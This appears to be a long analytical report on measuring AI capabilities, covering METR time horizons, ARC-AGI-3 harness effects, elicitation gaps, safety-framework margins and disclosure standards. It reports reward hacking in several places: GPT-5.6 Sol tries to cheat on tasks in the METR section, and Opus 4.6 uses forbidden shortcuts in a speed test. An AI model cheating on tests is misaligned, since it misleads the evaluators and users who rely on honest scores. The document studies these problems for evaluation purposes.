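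Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly three times and tries to cheat the other four times. Its success rate is 12.5% if METR counts cheating as failure, 25% if it discards those attempts, and 62.5% if it counts cheating as success. If the same thing happens on several long tasks, the choice of scoring rule changes the time horizon substantially.

Each rule rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed. This is the right rule for a product claim, because a customer who wants working software can't use a program that only passes the tests. But the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, just as a model that refuses a question may be able to answer it. METR believes that the wording of the task and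 the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions could therefore raise a model's score without making it more capable.

Discarding attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have succeeded as often in them as in its honest attempts at the same task. This overestimates the model's ability if it mostly cheats when stuck. Discarding also removes a task altogether if the model cheated in every attempt, which left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success assumes that a model that found the answer by cheating could also have worked it out honestly. That assumption is hard to defend when measuring programming ability, although finding the loophole may be relevant to a cybersecurity assessment.

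The 11.3-hour estimate is therefore not a safe upper limit for ruling out a capability, and it would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion depends partly on the developer's own results, but not on which of the three horizons is used.

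The same problem had come up on a smaller scale in the spring with GPT-5.4. According to an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, its horizon was about 13 hours if cheating counted as success and about 5.7 hours under the standard rule. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, slightly below the first figure and more than double the second, so the scoring rule appears to decide which model leads. A fair comparison would also need the Opus 4.6 horizon with cheating counted as success. The article also described the horizon as the time a model can work on its own, a misreading that METR warns against.

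### Keeping old and new results comparable

An evaluator who changes only the scoring or the curve can recalculate old results from stored runs. METR did this in March and compared the horizons before and after the correction for all the models in its analysis. New tasks require new runs, but some old models are no longer available. For its longest trend line, METR therefore joined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new values for later models and labelled them in the chart. Evaluators can prepare for such changes by re-testing a few models from different periods while they still have access to them.

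METR publishes both suite versions, the analysis code, the raw data and a dated list of changes on its results page, so a reader who finds 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in one article and 320 in another can work out that the model did not improve. If METR had replaced the old values, the reader could have mistaken the difference for progress. A separate version number for the March correction would have helped readers avoid the same mistake with Opus 4.6.

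Giving a range before the point estimate can also prevent false precision. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated a range of 75 to 350 minutes, followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. For GPT-5.6 Sol, no single range would have been enough, because each interval covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule but not the choice between rules. An evaluator should publish an estimate and interval for each rule it can defend, and mark which rule is standard so that readers can compare the result with those of other models.

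Readers also need to know which tasks a horizon covers. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with horizons on the tasks that AI companies' staff give to models. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on staff tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he infers from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, since a specialist may finish in a tenth of the time that METR's testers need, but Naam argues that this effect is too small to explain the whole gap. His comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be used to forecast how much office work a model can take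 over, but it does not show that METR miscalculated performance on its own tasks.

METR widened its range of tasks again on November 20, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks should help METR measure the strongest models, but human judgements of open-ended work add a new source of variation. The new horizons can show progress since Time Horizon 1.1 only if METR has tested some of the same models on both sets of tasks.

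## ARC-AGI-3 and changing harnesses: how elicitation effort shifts over time

METR re-tested old models when it changed its tasks and software, which let readers see how much of a new score came from the change. A new harness can affect scores much more than METR's change did. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and published two headline scores, 62.7% with its "Standard" harness and 99.9% with its "Provider Adapter" harness.

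ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the model took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%. The formula limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the points and the first a fifteenth. A model that forgets what it learned early in a game can therefore lose most of the points even if it starts well.

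The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize ran both at six effort settings on the semi-private games:

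| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

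The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. With the adapter, scores hardly varied with effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so 99.9% is the best of six single runs with similar scores, and there is little reason to think that high effort is better than maximum. All twelve runs also cost more than the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, so comparisons between Astra and other models on the leaderboard should account for cost as well as the harness.

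### Which claim each score supports

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with its own developer's tools for managing context. OpenAI reported the higher figure in its launch announcement, saying that Astra had saturated the test at 99.9%. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

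The adapter score is more relevant to a product claim, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products and offers both to outside developers. But it comes from puzzle games with fixed rules, so it is weak evidence about office work. The 62.7% score is better for a comparison claim, provided the other models' scores come from the same harness. For a rule-out claim, 62.7% would have been far too low as an upper limit on what Astra can do in these games.

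Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His evidence is that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result comes from the adapter at maximum effort and doesn't apply to the Standard harness. Using the adapter for this comparison is arguably reasonable, since the people who set the baseline could also remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize also tested Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run its own code. It treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no such tools.

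### How ARC Prize came to use two harnesses

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, it intended to report official scores without any harness beyond a short common prompt. It wanted to measure a model's general ability, and scores obtained with a harness written for these games would partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1% but left it at 0.0% on another game. The paper concludes that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example doesn't fit that conclusion well, because the game with the large gain was not one of the three that the paper names as the harness builders' targets. It does show that the model could understand the game and play it well with the right help.

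In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup was limiting its models' performance. After each action, the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

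These settings contain no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every user of a developer's API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

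The headline's comparison is also flawed because the two scores come from different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is its official score on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private games in its paper, but as harder in its later testing policy. They seem to have been easier for Sol, at least, since its official score on the semi-private games was only 7.8%.

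A later claim about Opus 5 is harder to assess. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's own open-source harness. Strands Agents presumably used the public games, since outsiders don't have access to the private ones. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a high score on them is weak evidence by itself. But if the Strands result holds up on private games, the official score of 30.2% greatly understates what Opus 5 can do.

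### Gains after the first test

The ability Sol showed in OpenAI's harness was already there when ARC Prize gave it 7.8%. Safety tests can also miss ability that a different harness would reveal. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run as fast as possible. Its best speedup was 190 times with Anthropic's standard harness and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a speedup of 200 times would take a human expert about eight hours, and 300 times about 40 hours. Changing the harness therefore moved the model's result from just below the eight-hour mark to well beyond the 40-hour one.

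Anthropic concluded that the limit came partly from its tooling rather than the model's underlying ability. The standard harness left room for improvement, but the size of the gain is less certain because both figures are the best of several runs and Opus 4.6 is known to have used forbidden shortcuts in a test of this kind.

OpenAI found a similar effect on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction to preserve the relevant context over a long attack. OpenAI concluded that testing some models without compaction under-elicits their capabilities. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 before adding compaction would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

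Some new harnesses also use more tokens or attempts, which can raise a score on their own, as AISI's budget experiments showed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a control to separate this effect from that of the harness itself on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In its main system, VISTA, the model updates a stored memory as it works. The paper compares this with a version in which the model keeps refining its play but the memory stays fixed. Equal scores would mean that the gain came from the extra work rather than from updating the memory. Extra computing can't explain Sol's gain, because its output tokens fell.

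### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements of this sort. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score, and a new harness adds 7. The harness then has a compute-equivalent gain of

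10^(7/10) ≈ 5

so it is worth as much as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Many were cheap compared with training a model.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 2024 work by METR as showing that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. Both estimates are for models that developers have long since replaced. The newer measurements for Sol, Astra and Opus 4.6 are in points or speedups. To convert them into equivalent training compute, a researcher would need results in the old harness for several models whose training compute is known. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

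A single conversion would also hide large differences between tasks. In the Duke experiment, the harness had no measurable effect on one game, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 1. On the other game, it raised the score from zero to almost perfect, and perhaps no realistic increase in training compute would have achieved that without a harness.

Gringras and Salahshoor more recently tried to quantify the effect of individual elicitation choices. In their illustration, a weakly elicited model shows only about 12% of the capability it would under the best conditions. They multiply nine fractions to get this, including 0.53 for a poorer harness and 0.69 for a lack of tools, and they caution that such factors are not really independent. They also point out that four of the fractions also reflect a change of model. The harness figure, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one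 harness with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another, so part of the loss is due to the weaker model.

### Separating the model's gain from the harness's

To separate the two, an evaluator has to test both models in both harnesses. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| New model | 50 | 60 | 10 |
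| Gain from the model | 20 | 18 | |

A developer that tested the old model in the old harness and the new model in the new one would report a rise from 30 to 60. If the evaluator changes the model first, the model accounts for 20 of the 30 points and the harness for the remaining 10. If the harness changes first, it accounts for 12 and the model for 18. Neither order is more correct, so the evaluator should attribute 18 to 20 points to the model and 10 to 12 to the harness. Averaging the two orders gives single figures of 19 for the model and 11 for the harness.

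The ranges are narrow because the harness helps both models by nearly the same amount. The difference between its two effects is

(60 − 50) − (42 − 30) = −2

On a test with 100 tasks and four independent runs, this difference would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the evaluator couldn't say that the harness helps the old model more. The new model's average gain of 19 points would have a standard error of about 5, small enough to show that the new model is better. Using the same tasks in all four runs would usually reduce both errors.

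Published comparisons often leave out one of the four scores. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. This comparison omits Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games. On the public games, OpenAI's two settings multiplied Sol's score by about 2.9. If they had the same effect on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22.5%.

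In that case, the model would account for 55 to 77 of the 92 points and the harness for the remaining 15 to 37. The estimate is rough, but the lower figure for the model comes directly from the two Standard scores, and it is still a very large improvement. Astra's advance was therefore real, although comparing 99.9% with 7.8% exaggerated it.

ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. If it also tests at least one older model with the adapter, future comparisons will have all four scores.

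### Reduced testing of Claude Opus 5

Elicitation effort can also fall from one model to the next. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests, with no expert red-teaming and no trials with human participants. Its reason was that Opus 5 was no more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in this field. Anthropic generally allows itself to skip such costly work for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. It also thinks that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if the necessary protections are already in place.

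This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. A trial with PhD-level biologists takes days, and a company that releases a model every few weeks can't repeat it each time. If Mythos 5 is stronger in every relevant respect, a full set of tests on it also covers Opus 5.

Anthropic decided to test less because of a judgement that fuller testing might have overturned. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar automated scores. In a task on designing RNA sequences, one of Opus 5's eight attempts beat the best of 57 human participants at predicting which sequences would work best. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger came mostly from longer tasks. When the models could study eight graded earlier attempts at the RNA task and had 24 hours to improve on them, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. In the small protein-design experiment, an early checkpoint of Opus 5 failed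 in both runs.

Anthropic attributes those failures to Opus 5's habit of endlessly checking its own work. In several cases, Opus 5 spent hours repairing a checking procedure before it had any results to check. A better harness might well correct this, for example by limiting the time for checks or requiring a first set of designs by a deadline. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help from a model is a "challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". Under-elicitation may therefore partly explain the weakness that Anthropic cited in ranking Opus 5 below Mythos 5.

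The protections Anthropic applied to Opus 5 limit the consequences of a mistake about known weapons. They are less reassuring about the more serious CB-2 threshold for new weapons, because Anthropic relied on the same comparison to conclude that Opus 5 does not cross it. Any under-elicitation in the tests of Mythos 5 would also make that conclusion less reliable. Anthropic could reduce the risk cheaply by repeating the protein-design experiment several times with the final model and a harness that interrupts the checking. If Opus 5 then matched Mythos 5, Anthropic would have good reason to run the human trials.

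### Academic tests of older models

Academic researchers often use less elicitation than developers and test older models. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or other applied fields. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale, to measure how far the models in these papers were behind the best publicly available model at the time of testing. If a paper tested several models, they generally counted the strongest.

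The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. Its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of testing, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, but even there the typical paper did not test the best model available. The gap may be smaller because these papers were more careful than average, or the dates estimated for the other papers may be too late, which would make the models they tested look more outdated than they were.

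Weak or unknown elicitation adds to the problem. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. They describe a hypothetical medical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract two years later could easily mistake this for a finding about current systems.

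Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract most of this information from titles and abstracts, so individual papers may be misclassified. They also did not repeat any study with a newer model, and some of the negative findings might still hold if they did. But an old model's failure with little elicitation is weak evidence that its successors, or even the same model in a better harness, cannot do the task.

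### Allowances for future elicitation in safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework can allow for later improvements in elicitation by requiring a margin below the threshold, repeating the tests, or assuming a well-resourced attacker in the first test. Anthropic has used all three to some extent but has seldom quantified them.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", a phrase that gives no numerical margin. In a comment on the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which discussed the 2024 policy, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but considered the risk low because the models were so far below the thresholds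 that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

Anthropic's 2024 policy set thresholds for repeating tests at six months since the last full assessment or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The time limit was a useful addition because a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 can improve a model more than a fourfold increase in compute would, without any further training.

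Anthropic explicitly forecast the effect of better elicitation on Opus 4.6 by asking 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to harnesses and tools would more likely than not turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, found that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported the final result as 0 of 16. It doesn't describe a similar follow-up with the other eleven, so the procedure could only correct overestimates of the model. Three months is also short for a model that customers may use for a year or more.

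Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In April 2026, it issued version 3.1, which made what it called two minor clarifications to version 3, including a clearer definition of the threshold for AI research. The Opus 5 system card describes Anthropic's current commitment as "regularly evaluating our models against catastrophic risk thresholds". This wording sets no interval between evaluations, and the card's description of the process gives no numerical margin for better harnesses. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, which give it an opportunity to reconsider older ones.

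OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators puts more weight on the attacker's resources. To test the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends using the harness, tools and "budget a capable user would reasonably use". This standard is qualitative, but in the gpt-oss study OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with perhaps several million dollars for computing. Even with a generous budget, evaluators can use only the methods that exist at the time of the test.

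A numerical margin would have to cover both chance variation and expected improvements before the next test. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a test with 100 tasks, better harnesses have been adding about one point a month, and the developer tests every six months. The developer should allow six points for the harnesses and about eight for chance, so it would treat a model as safely below the threshold only if it scored 46% or less. If better harnesses then added 12 points, the old model's gain in the two-by-two example, a model with a true score of 46% would reach 58%, still below the threshold. A jump of 25 points, like Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, would take it to 71%.

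Because improvements can come in such jumps, a developer should also repeat the test whenever a substantially better harness appears, even if the six months have not ended. Retesting helps only if the developer can still add protections. Developers can't do this once they have published the weights, so for those models the margin has to be large enough from the start.

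## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports contain

A safety margin means little to readers who don't know which version the developer tested, with what budget and in how many attempts. Several organisations have listed the details that a report should disclose. The most thorough list is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and on each one a report earns half a point for the minimum information and a full point for further specified details. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test could still score well.

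Four other texts cover some of the same topics. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators divides their work into three kinds of claim, about capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers automatically graded tests but leaves tests of AI agents to other documents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), applies to evaluators of all kinds. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that collects published results and shows which details are missing.

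None of the five is legally binding. In the table, "required" means a report can't get full STREAM credit without the item, and "optional" means Evaluation Cards has a place for the item but accepts results without it.

| | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook | International Network | Canada | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Required | Advised | Advised | Advised | Optional |
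| Fine-tuning stage | Partly required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Token or time budget | Required | Advised | Advised (reasoning effort) | Absent | Optional |
| Number of attempts | Required | Advised | Advised | Advised | Optional |
| Elicitation | Required | Advised | Advised | Advised in general terms | Optional |
| Uncertainty | Required | Absent | Advised | Advised | Not part of its checks |
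| Settings tried and discarded | Partly required | Absent | Advised | Absent | Absent |

### Versions, budgets and discarded settings

STREAM requires developers to list the versions they tested, state whether any was identical to the released model and name the safeguards that were active. When a developer reports the highest score across checkpoints, as Anthropic does for its biology tests, a reader could use this list to count the checkpoints. None of the other four texts requires or recommends such a list. STREAM also comes closest to covering fine-tuning stages, because it requires developers to disclose safety training and any fine-tuning done for the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. They note that the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because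 removing refusals had damaged the model.

If a developer tested only an earlier or alternative version, full credit requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ from those of the released model. There is no established method for this, so McCaslin and colleagues accept a comparison on an unsaturated test, an outline of the differences in training or a brief qualitative description. The last option is too lenient for a claim that rules out a capability, because a developer could satisfy it with one reassuring sentence.

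OpenAI gives the most detailed advice on budgets. It recommends that reports state turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost, and the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it. When evaluators run each system in its own best harness, OpenAI recommends labeling the result a comparison of systems, not of models. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also recommends plotting success against the length of the run. Under STREAM, a report must state the token or time limit to earn full credit on elicitation, but can earn half credit without it.

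STREAM lets developers choose the summary statistic but requires a brief reason for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues expect that the mean and the maximum will usually be the most informative. The mean describes typical behaviour, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The International Network similarly recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

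The International Network is the only one of the five to ask for a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. It also recommends dividing a test into three separate parts, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The network describes tuning and reporting on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

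The small final set makes the reported score noisier, but the network's percentages are a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a large test can reserve a bigger share of it for the final score. The network tells evaluators to keep records of discarded settings but doesn't clearly tell them to publish how many settings they tried.

### What a confidence interval covers

STREAM and the Canadian guidance both ask for a measure of uncertainty, but their examples measure different things. One STREAM example reports a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would give almost exactly this interval, since 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is about 5.1 points. It therefore seems to leave out luck in the choice of questions. Another STREAM example describes a test of 48 questions. On a test of that size, luck of this kind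 could have a standard error of up to

√(0.473 × 0.527 / 48) ≈ 7.2 points

An interval that included variation from the choice of tasks could extend about 14 points either way instead of 5. ISED defines the interval as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%. This definition is more useful for both product and rule-out claims because customers and attackers will give the model new tasks. A report should say which kind of variation its interval covers.

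ISED also warns that a model scoring 87% may be no better than one scoring 83%, because their intervals overlap. Miller's question-by-question comparison might still show a real difference, however.

### The EU Code of Practice and NIST's guidance

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may use other methods instead. The institute gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these obligations, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

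The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix of the Code that covers elicitation. Developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. These methods must match what likely attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include changing the computing budget, harness, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. The Code sets no minimum number of tokens or attempts, so the standard can rise as methods improve.

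The Code also covers testing during development. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute. These evaluations don't have to meet the appendix's elicitation standard, which makes frequent testing practical but means that a low score is weak evidence for a rule-out claim. A developer that uses early checkpoints in its final safety case should say which scores came from lighter tests and which from full ones.

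The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. The International Network's document, which builds on this work, still linked to the draft in July.

In a separate NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variation in scores by source. They tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An evaluator could use it to separate variation due to the choice of questions from variation between runs.

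### Three model reports compared with STREAM

Published reports contain much less than these texts ask for. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. Usually two of them scored each test independently, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might score some items differently.

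At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and 8 of the 16 were fully met somewhere. No report met the other seven. Individual tests did worse than these combined figures suggest:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one protocol test, 8 of 22 on long biological questions |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

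All three companies left out sample questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what results would have changed their conclusions. They often differed on simpler items. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each company could improve its reports just by including what another already publishes.

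Reed and colleagues also show how a test's format can hide progress. When OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, the model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later used the harder format it recommends, in which the model must choose every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the easier format in its report, but a reader would have needed the second pair of scores to see that o3 was probably a real improvement over o1.

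These three reports are well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. Some newer reports include details missing from these three, such as the SecureBio results for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals. Without a similar comparison of recent reports, it is hard to tell how widespread the improvement is.

### Elicitation details from eight developers

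In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public documents with the EU Code's standard for elicitation. It found relevant details from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The xAI entry is slightly too harsh, since the institute notes elsewhere that xAI named the testing software and agent harness for its cybersecurity tests.

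Even the three more open companies reported results that are hard to compare, because they used different numbers of attempts. Anthropic used five attempts on long virology tasks, OpenAI used 12 on cybersecurity tasks, and Google used 10 to 50 on its own cybersecurity tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 23% in five attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50. OpenAI also said it had used helpful-only versions, harnesses and special prompts where relevant, but it did not say which tests each applied to.

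The institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final safety tests on the version they released. It found no such statement from the other four. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested helpful-only versions, so even a clear statement doesn't mean that every result came from the released version.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues examined far more results but in much less depth. They based their reporting scheme on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who produce or use evaluations. They then combined results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The number of results is 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text.

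One survey checked whether evaluation results came with the details needed to repeat the test. These were the temperature setting, which controls randomness in the model's answers, and the maximum number of tokens, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for tests of agents. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure in the survey, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the evaluation plan and the run limits. McFadyen and colleagues' smaller survey of token limits points to the same problem.

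Developers disclosed less than third parties did for the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where Reuel and colleagues had results from both. On average, the developers' records contained 0% of the basic details, and the third parties' records contained 16.6%.

These figures describe what the website could collect, which may be less than what developers published. A token limit in a footnote of a system card, for example, may never reach a leaderboard or the database. The effect is clearest in the audit's figure for benchmark documentation. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 required fields (10.7%), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching information card in the database that supplies much of this material. Because more than half had no card, the median would be low even if the benchmarks' original papers were thorough. At least one of the 28 fields was also new, so nobody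 could have filled it in before the project began.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score, so readers could seldom check a developer's result against anyone else's. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for a benchmark with 50 questions as for one with 5,000.

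To combine results, the website also has to match different names for the same model. Reuel and colleagues give the example of "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which may refer to one model. "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, while "gpt-4" has referred to different versions over time. Merging the names makes results easier to find but can hide changes between versions.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

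Publishing some details could help an attacker. A complete set of questions about biological weapons could serve as a study guide, and a working method for getting past a model's safeguards could be used immediately. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit these details without losing credit if an independent body, such as a government institute, receives them and publishes a statement about them. ISED recommends giving the public a general description, trusted institutions more detail, and the developer the full findings, including any weaknesses it needs to fix. It suggests that evaluators who can't publish a dataset explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

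This objection is a good reason to withhold questions, answers and methods of attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of checkpoints, the token limit or the confidence interval, because those details would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may later train on them, deliberately or not. ISED recommends keeping a large share of the questions private. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single sample question carries little of this risk, and that readers would learn a good deal about a private test from it.
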